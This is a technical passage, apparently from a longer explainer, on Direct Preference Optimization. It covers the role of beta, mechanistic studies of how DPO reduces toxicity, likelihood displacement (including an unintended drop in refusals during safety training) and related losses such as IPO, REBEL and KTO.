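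Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight, raising the log-probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones at a constant rate. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until the end of the output. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss further by making rejected answers less likely.

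The weight applies equally to every token in both answers. DPO has no information about which sentence made the rejected answer worse. But if both answers begin with the same words, those tokens have the same log-probabilities in each, so their gradients cancel.

### Writing and running it

The loss takes only a few lines of code:

```
# pol_w, pol_l: policy log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers
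# ref_w, ref_l: reference log-probabilities, computed in advance

reward_w = beta * (pol_w - ref_w)
reward_l = beta * (pol_l - ref_l)
margin   = reward_w - reward_l
loss     = mean(-log_sigmoid(margin))

log(mean(reward_w), mean(reward_l), mean(margin > 0))
update(policy, gradient(loss))
```

The logged values, which don't affect training, show whether the margin is growing because chosen answers are gaining probability or rejected ones are losing it. They also show how many pairs the implicit reward ranks correctly.

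Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that storing the reference model's log-probabilities before training, instead of running that model alongside the one being trained, cuts peak memory by about half.

By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, the RMSprop optimiser and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, reached by a linear warm-up over 150 steps. For summarisation they raised $\beta$ from their usual 0.1 to 0.5. Other developers did not get good results from DPO until the autumn of 2023, and Lambert singles out "surprisingly low learning rates" as the setting they had to discover. DPO may need such low rates partly because an answer's log-probability is a sum over many tokens. If the rejected answer in the worked example had 250 tokens, making each of them just 2% less likely would lower its log-probability by about 5.

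Training can also stop before it has used all the data. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, prepared 24,576 pairs but stopped after about 6,000, when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), which used DPO to make models less inclined to endorse a chosen value, used the margin on held-out pairs both to decide when to stop training and to choose between versions of the model. Selecting by margin favours ever larger margins, whereas the held-out loss also penalises overconfidence when labels disagree. Neither measure shows how well the model writes, so developers still need to look at samples.

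### The two effects of β

Lambert treats $\beta$ in DPO as the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as in the KL-regularised objective. This describes the optimum, but training may stop far short of it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that $\beta$ also changes how fast the policy moves.

Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's log ratio minus the rejected one's, before multiplying by $\beta$. In the worked example, $\Delta = 7$. The margin is $\beta\Delta$, and the derivative of the loss is

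$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The $\beta$ inside the logistic function determines how large the gap must become before the pair loses influence. The weight falls to 0.05 at a gap of about 30 with $\beta = 0.1$, and at about 300 with $\beta = 0.01$. The $\beta$ in front scales the whole update, so the coefficient at the start of training is $\beta/2$. Reducing $\beta$ tenfold lets the gap grow much larger, but makes the first step ten times smaller under plain gradient descent.

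Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3 4B Instruct on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, with plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The initial gradients were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. The policy's final KL divergence from the reference model was higher at $\beta = 0.002$ (0.83 per token) than at $\beta = 0.01$ (0.54), but at the smallest value, 0.0005, the policy hardly moved.

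A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose that a pair stops having any practical effect once its push falls below some tolerance $\tau$, which depends on the noise in the gradients, the learning-rate schedule and the length of training. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ gives the final gap:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left( \frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1 \right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

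If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start. The gap is largest at $\beta \approx 4.6\tau$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further. With $\tau$ at about 0.0006, as in Kruzhilov's runs, the formula gives no movement at $\beta = 0.001$ and gaps of 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The measured gaps followed a curve of roughly this shape.

At ordinary settings, lowering $\beta$ mostly does increase drift, as the usual reading holds. The common value of 0.1 is far above the value at which drift peaked in these runs. Most developers also use optimisers such as AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size and so largely cancel constant factors such as the $\beta$ that multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov still saw training stall under AdamW when $\beta$ was very small.

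A more common mistake is to compare losses between runs. The DPO loss depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so a run with half the $\beta$ and twice the gap $\Delta$ has the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model on UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical throughout, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. The validation loss can help decide when to stop a run, but it can't be used to choose $\beta$.

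Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by $\beta$ and subtract a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left( \frac{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2} \right), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The optimum is unchanged, but the initial push is now 0.5 for any $\beta$, so the learning rate alone sets the step size. Under plain gradient descent, adjusting the learning rate of the standard loss would give the same updates, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the new loss produces better models. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the new loss becomes $-\Delta/2$, whose push stays constant instead of fading. This is essentially the version that produced repeated words for Rafailov and colleagues, and it was also the least stable setting in Kruzhilov's runs. All the experiments used models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters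 and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

Calling $\beta$ the "KL coefficient" is slightly too simple, even as a description of the optimum. Suppose labellers choose according to $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/s)$, where $s$ measures how noisy they are, and the KL penalty has coefficient $\lambda$. Then $\lambda$ and $s$ appear in the DPO loss only as the ratio $\beta = \lambda/s$. The usual derivation sets $s$ to 1, which makes $\beta$ equal to $\lambda$. In general, a higher $\beta$ can mean either a stronger penalty or more reliable labels, and comparisons alone can't distinguish the two.

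### What changes inside the network

A transformer passes a vector for each token, the hidden state, from layer to layer, and the last hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block with thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its own vector to the hidden state, multiplied by an activation that depends on the current hidden state.

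Lee and colleagues made the first detailed study of what DPO does to these parts, looking at toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model even then. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxicity from the hidden states, then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Many of these neurons promoted swear words and insults. For DPO, they used GPT-2's ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences as the chosen answers and continuations they had steered towards toxicity as the rejected ones. On prompts designed to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

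DPO left the toxic neurons' vectors almost unchanged. Every parameter matrix had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version from before training, where 1 means the same direction. Many small changes across the layers added up to a shift in the hidden state, which then activated the toxic neurons less strongly. Lee and colleagues then made seven of those neurons easier to activate by multiplying their input weights by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, because DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce abuse without removing it.

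Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) revised part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They took the original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to the average values they have after DPO, changing nothing else. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly by lowering these activations, this should have reproduced most of the improvement. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

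The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is normally positive or negative. Copying the post-DPO activations of all four groups into the original model reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did in Llama and Gemma, and more than DPO did in the other two models. Because the four groups include every neuron whose shift reduced toxicity, this result confirms that the effect is spread out but doesn't identify a circuit. The method also treats toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another.

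Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, describe DPO as little more than adding one fixed vector to the hidden state. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with $\beta = 1$ and measured how its final hidden state moved on held-out prompts. The shifts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities to the average shift mostly well above 0.9. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states brought its behaviour back close to the original model's.

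Raina and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker than their measurements. It relies on an identity for two candidate next tokens after the same text, where the difference in log-probability is the dot product of the hidden state and the difference between the tokens' output embeddings. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses the same identity but restricts it to a single next-token comparison. Once two answers diverge, every later token has a different context, and different pairs of answers involve different words, so the identity doesn't imply one direction for all prompts. The measured shifts are also only nearly parallel. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the part specific to a prompt is about a third as long as the shared part. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models "how to behave, not what to believe", but none of their tests measures belief.

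The changes to the weights look quite different from a single vector. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after DPO. In Tülu 3, a family of open models, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8B version and 95.2% in the 70B version, whereas supervised fine-tuning typically left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The altered weights were scattered through nearly all the matrices, and in the 8B model the changes had 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with the single-vector result because rank counts the independent directions in a matrix, however small their contribution. A full-rank change can still move the hidden state mainly in one direction on a given set of prompts.

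"Unchanged" here means equal to within $10^{-5}$ in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values this format can store are about 0.0001 apart, so some of these weights may have received updates too small to change the stored value. Still, training only the weights that changed seems to be sufficient. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with all the other weights frozen, the final weights matched those of the full run to within $10^{-4}$, and the average score on five reasoning tests was slightly higher, at 41.9% against 40.3%.

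Lee and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty keeps the changes small, as did Yang and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that the training data matters more, at least for the number of weights that change. Removing the penalty from a reinforcement-learning run barely affected that number. In Zephyr 7B, which they classify as a DPO model trained on answers unlike its own, only 7.7% of the weights stayed the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% unchanged. The comparison relies partly on released models that also differ in other ways, so it can't completely isolate the effect of the data.

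## Why the probability of preferred answers can fall

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the margin. In the pair from the previous section, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −42 under the reference model. If training moves these to −45 and −57, the log ratios become −5 and −15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 1.0 and the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.31. The chosen answer is then about 150 times less likely than it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer about three million times less likely.

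A policy that gave the two answers log-probabilities of −39 and −51 would have the same loss, even though its chosen answer has become more likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability these two answers lose goes to other answers, and the loss contains no term for those.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the preference loss also falls. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

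Some displacement is compatible with DPO working as intended. In the earlier three-answer example, B has a higher reward than A but still loses a little probability in the exact solution. Sampling both answers from the reference model also makes a fall more likely. The average log ratio over the reference model's own answers is, by definition, $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap between the chosen and rejected log ratios, then on fresh pairs

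$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] = \frac{\bar\Delta}{2} - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

The chosen answers lose log-probability on average whenever the divergence exceeds half the gap.

### One prompt and one token

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on having many training examples or many tokens per answer, or on the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested whether it still occurs with a single prompt and one-token answers. Their prompts asked whether a statement was something the model would say. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a single pair of answers, such as "No" preferred over "Never". They did this ten times for each pair of tokens,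 each time with a randomly chosen prompt, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
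| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yeah", "yes", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitals or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. The probability went to these harmless variants when the two answers had opposite meanings, but when the answers had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of the chosen answer.

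These figures are the largest falls between any two training steps, averaged over the runs, and don't show the final probabilities. In OLMo, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps of training to prefer "No" to "Never". By step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, so the reversal of meaning was temporary, although "No" itself didn't recover. In Gemma, "No" finished 0.84 above its starting probability despite a dip, and in Llama, "Sure" finished 0.86 above.

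The experiment still shows that displacement doesn't require a large dataset or long answers. The chosen token also lost probability in models that hadn't undergone supervised fine-tuning, although among these only Gemma moved towards "Yes" when trained to prefer "No".

### Why similar answers fall together

The reason lies in how the two halves of the DPO gradient interact. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to the weights. After a small step of gradient descent on one pair, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

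$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's change is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin doesn't shrink. But the chosen answer loses probability if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be longer. If the chosen and rejected gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, the chosen answer changes by −0.35 and the rejected one by −0.90.

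For one-token answers, the fall has a geometric explanation. A token's score, which determines its probability, is the dot product of the hidden state with the token's output embedding, $W_z$. The DPO gradient moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the score of every token whose embedding points that way.

Suppose that embeddings have just two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, and that training prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between their embeddings is (1, −1). Moving the hidden state by that amount has these effects:

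| Token | Output embedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

"No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but the probability of "Yes" has risen the most. "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it also means moving towards agreement. A second step of the same size would raise the probability of "Yes" to 0.76.

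Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, but Razin and colleagues found a similar geometry in all six of the model and token combinations they tested. The part of $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ at right angles to the chosen token's embedding was always longer than the part along it. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma, the lengths were 3.14 and 0.16, so hardly any of the push was in the direction of "No".

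Training also updates the output embeddings, and this favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and only the embeddings change, training on a single pair of one-token answers can't lower the chosen token's probability. This counts against Ren and Sutherland's suggestion that pushing down an unlikely rejected answer squeezes probability towards whatever is already most likely. In the linear model they analysed, the upward push on the chosen token always offsets that effect.

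### The CHES score

Longer answers involve many hidden states, and all positions share the same output embeddings. An update that makes a token less likely at one position therefore affects other positions with similar hidden states. Razin and colleagues worked out this effect by treating each hidden state as a freely trainable vector. The result is a sum of dot products between hidden states, with coefficients that depend on the model's predictions. On average over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set them all to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

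$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\, y_{w,<k}}, \quad H_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\, y_{l,<k}},$$

where $h_{x,\, y_{<k}}$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer's $k$-th token. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. If $H_w = (3, 1)$ and $H_l = (4, 1)$, the score is $13 - 10 = 3$. If $H_l = (1, 3)$ instead, it is $6 - 10 = -4$. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients, and needs only a forward pass over the data.

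To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, split them into five groups of 512 from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the further the log-probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose instead. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the answers and the dot product of their last hidden states, failed to predict displacement. The developers of DPO-Positive, one of the proposed remedies, had suggested edit distance as a cause.

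CHES also depends partly on the lengths of the two answers. Nearly all the dot products between hidden states are positive, so a long rejected answer raises the score and a long chosen answer lowers it. The highest-scoring pairs often had the longer answer on the rejected side, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of length. A length-normalised version averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

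### Training a model to refuse

The most serious example comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two answers to each from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose between the two.

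After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness that could explain these drops.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO then trained the model to make one refusal less likely than the other, much as with "Never" and "No", and some of the probability went to compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals produced the drop, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals. When both answers were of the same type, choosing the preferred one at random gave similar results to using the reward model, so the drop wasn't caused by the reward model breaking ties badly.

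The learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, was the highest one tried that still reduced the loss over the epoch, and it was five times Rafailov and colleagues' default. A lower rate might have done less damage. When the researchers instead paired human-labelled refusals with human-labelled non-refusals from a range of models, the chosen answers gained probability and refusals didn't decline, but that run also used a lower learning rate, $10^{-6}$.

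These pairs were on-policy at the start of training, so sampling from the current model doesn't prevent displacement. It can even worsen it, because a model that usually refuses will often produce two refusals. Pairs of similar answers also become a problem in later rounds of self-rewarding training.

### When it matters

Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is usually harmful. Developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, where a request may have thousands of acceptable answers and the probability lost by the preferred answer can easily go to another good one. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, so almost any displacement does serious harm by moving probability to wrong ones. Several earlier studies had found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

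A fall in log-probability can also look worse than it is. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens. If the probability of one unusual word falls from 0.01 to 0.00007, the whole answer's log-probability drops by about 5, as in the opening example, even if every other token is as likely as before. The policy might still write almost the same answer with a more ordinary word. The paper attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward, since training on two answers can't fully account for all the unseen ones. Its remedy is a regularisation term that acts mainly on low-probability tokens.

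It is still unclear how much displacement matters in models much larger than 8 billion parameters, the largest size Razin and colleagues tested. Within their range, larger models were not obviously less prone to it. In the one-token test, the preferred answer's probability fell most in the largest model.

### Choosing different pairs

One remedy is to remove the training pairs that cause the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which is fewer than 20 pairs. This increased refusals more than keeping all the data and changing the loss did. An epoch on so few pairs involves far fewer updates, which would limit the damage anyway but doesn't explain the improvement. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

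Filtering so heavily discards many pairs that may contain useful information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes MixDPO, which keeps them and trains in a planned order. On Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, MixDPO consistently outperformed two losses designed to limit displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but treats them as comparison signals about an underlying objective instead of directly increasing their margins.

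### Changing the loss

The other approach is to make the loss depend on the chosen answer's own probability. The simplest version adds a supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

SLiC-HF's loss has a similar term. If $s = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the strength of DPO's push on a pair, then with the supervised term added, the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to $(s + \lambda)\|g_w\|^2 - s\, g_w \cdot g_l$, so a large enough $\lambda$ keeps it from falling. In the refusal experiment this prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusals more. The best values of $\lambda$ were 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. DPO's push starts at $\beta/2 = 0.05$, so the supervised term was initially 2 times as strong for Llama and 20 times as strong for Gemma, and training was closer to imitating chosen answers than to comparing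 pairs. Like imitation, the supervised term also reinforces chosen answers that are poor.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model. With $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ for the two log ratios, its margin is

$$\beta\big(\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)\big).$$

While the penalty is active, the chosen answer's log-probability counts $1 + \lambda$ times as much as the rejected one's. Once the chosen answer returns to its reference probability, the loss is ordinary DPO again. MixDPO outperformed both DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term.

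*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead weakens the downward push on the rejected answer by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. The margin becomes $\beta(\rho_w - f\rho_l)$. The factor can stay fixed or change gradually during training.

The two policies from the start of this section have the same DPO loss, but each of these changes favours the one whose chosen answer became more likely:

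| Loss | Log-probabilities −45 and −57 | Log-probabilities −39 and −51 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| DPO with supervised term, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 0.36 | 0.34 |

DPO-Shift usually raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to DPO, but it slows the growth of the margin. After one step, the chosen answer's log-probability differs from DPO's by an amount proportional to $(1 - f)\, g_w \cdot g_l$, and the margin differs by an amount proportional to $(1 - f)(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$. Yang and colleagues measured both quantities on UltraFeedback's test pairs, using Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. The first was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. When a pair's gradients point in opposing directions, the first quantity is negative, and the chosen answer's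 probability grows more slowly than under DPO.

The DPO-Shift paper recommends keeping $f$ close to 1, which raised the chosen answers' probability while only slightly reducing the share of test pairs ranked correctly. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B models trained this way could outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a set of questions graded by an LLM judge. However, the RLHF solution is no longer the optimum of DPO-Shift's loss, because the shifted margin at that solution doesn't generally equal the true difference in reward.

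Yang and colleagues also found UltraFeedback pairs in which both answers were "Female." Exact duplicates have no effect in DPO because their gradients cancel. With DPO-Shift, the gradients don't cancel completely, so training raises the probability of the duplicated answer.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Earlier work had derived DPO-style losses from other divergences built from a convex function. Pipano and colleagues show that the function doesn't have to be convex and identify the exact condition under which the problem remains tractable. This gives a wider choice of penalties that might resist displacement.

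### Training where the answers diverge

A more selective method, critical-branch DPO, trains only on the branching token, the first token at which the two answers differ. *Aligning Where It Matters* (Li, 2026) developed it for recommendation systems that represent each item as a short hierarchical sequence of tokens. The early tokens carry most of the information about what an item is and whether a user will want it. In ordinary DPO, the later tokens also contribute to the margin and the gradient, and they can interfere so much that the model doesn't improve at the branching token, where the choice matters most. Critical-branch DPO removes these later tokens from the loss and guarantees a larger margin at the branching token. Li reports that it was effective on two recommendation datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand-1K.

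The guarantee covers only the margin, so the chosen token's probability can still fall. For example, "No" and "Never" differ at their first and only token, and DPO still moved probability to "Yes". The method also depends on the first difference being important. That is plausible for item codes arranged from general to specific, but one essay may begin with "The" and another with "In" when they differ in quality only several paragraphs later.

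## Other losses built on the same comparison

The DPO loss on a pair is a function of the margin alone, and many later losses keep the margin but change the function. As before, let $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ be the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, so that

$$\Delta = \rho_w - \rho_l, \qquad m = \beta\Delta.$$

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write this family as

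$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

DPO uses the logistic function $f(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(m)$. The hinge $\max(0, 1-m)$ gives a version of SLiC-HF with a reference model, and a squared function gives IPO.

All three functions come from binary classification. Counting wrongly ranked pairs gives a step function with no useful gradient, so statisticians replace the step with a convex curve. The curve must slope downwards at a margin of zero, where every pair starts, so that the first update raises the margin. Tang and colleagues list several other suitable curves, including the exponential loss from the classification algorithm AdaBoost.

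Replacing the reward with a policy, as DPO does, works for any of these functions. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimises $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the RLHF optimum for the reward that a reward model would learn using the same $f$, so the choice of $f$ determines how comparisons are converted into rewards.

### IPO and unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) for a case that DPO handles badly, in which labellers always prefer the same answer. If they pick $y_w$ with probability $p$, the DPO optimum has $\sigma(m) = p$, so the best gap is

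$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the same result as a ratio of probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the fraction in brackets grows without limit, and so does any positive power of it. In that limit, the optimal policy never gives the rejected answer, however probable that answer was under the reference model. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 does not change this optimum.

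Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous. The loss sets no limit on the margins, though shared weights and limited training time keep them finite in practice.

IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

A label for the other answer reverses the sign of $\Delta$. Averaging over both kinds of label, the loss is lowest at $\Delta^* = (p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two losses have these optima:

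| Probability of preferring the chosen answer | Best $\Delta$ under DPO | Best $\Delta$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1 | Infinite | 5 |

With a gap of 5, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's is about 150 times what it was under the reference model. Doubling $\beta$ halves this gap, so $\beta$ still limits drift from the reference model even when everyone prefers the same answer. The squared loss also reduces the gap if it exceeds the target.

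IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. If both answers in each pair come from the same distribution, the reward it learns for an answer is the share of comparisons that the answer would win against that distribution, up to a constant and a scale. This share exists even if preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. But IPO has the same target for every pair on which all raters agree, whether the chosen answer is slightly better or far better.

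### Fitting the margin to a reward gap

If each answer has a numerical reward, the loss can use the actual difference as its target. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REBEL}} = \big(\beta\Delta_t - G\big)^2, \qquad G = r(x,y) - r(x,y'),$$

where $\Delta_t$ measures log ratios against $\pi_t$, the policy at the start of the current round. As in DPO's derivation, the partition function cancels, and the KL-regularised optimum satisfies $\beta\Delta_t = G$ exactly. Neither answer needs a "chosen" label because the sign of $G$ shows which is better.

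Multiplying the IPO loss by $\beta^2$ gives $(m - \tfrac12)^2$, so IPO is the same regression with every reward gap set to one half. Distilled DPO (Fisch et al., 2024) applies the regression to observed ratings in a fixed dataset.

If the REBEL loss reaches zero on every possible pair, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

an update that optimisation researchers call mirror descent. In the earlier three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of the best answer rises from 0.20 to 0.53 in the first round and to 0.80 in the second, which is where a single round with $\beta = 0.5$ would have ended. Theoretical work on self-rewarding training uses the squared loss because this exact solution is easy to follow from round to round.

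In each round, REBEL samples one answer from the current policy and takes the other from the policy or from an existing dataset. Unlike DPO, it typically uses a reward model to score both answers, but it doesn't need PPO's value model or its limits on each update. Gao and colleagues found that REBEL outperformed both PPO and DPO at summarisation with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their Llama 3 8B model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

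### Learning from single answers

Users often rate one answer with a thumb up or down and never see an alternative. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only this kind of label. For a single answer with log ratio $\rho$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_g\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\rho - z)\big] & \text{if the answer is good,} \\ \lambda_b\big[1 - \sigma(z - \beta\rho)\big] & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

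The baseline $z$ replaces the other answer and is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The weights $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$ let good and bad answers count differently, for instance when one kind is much more common. Developers can also train on ordinary pairs, and *GPO* (2025) explains that each answer then contributes its own term.

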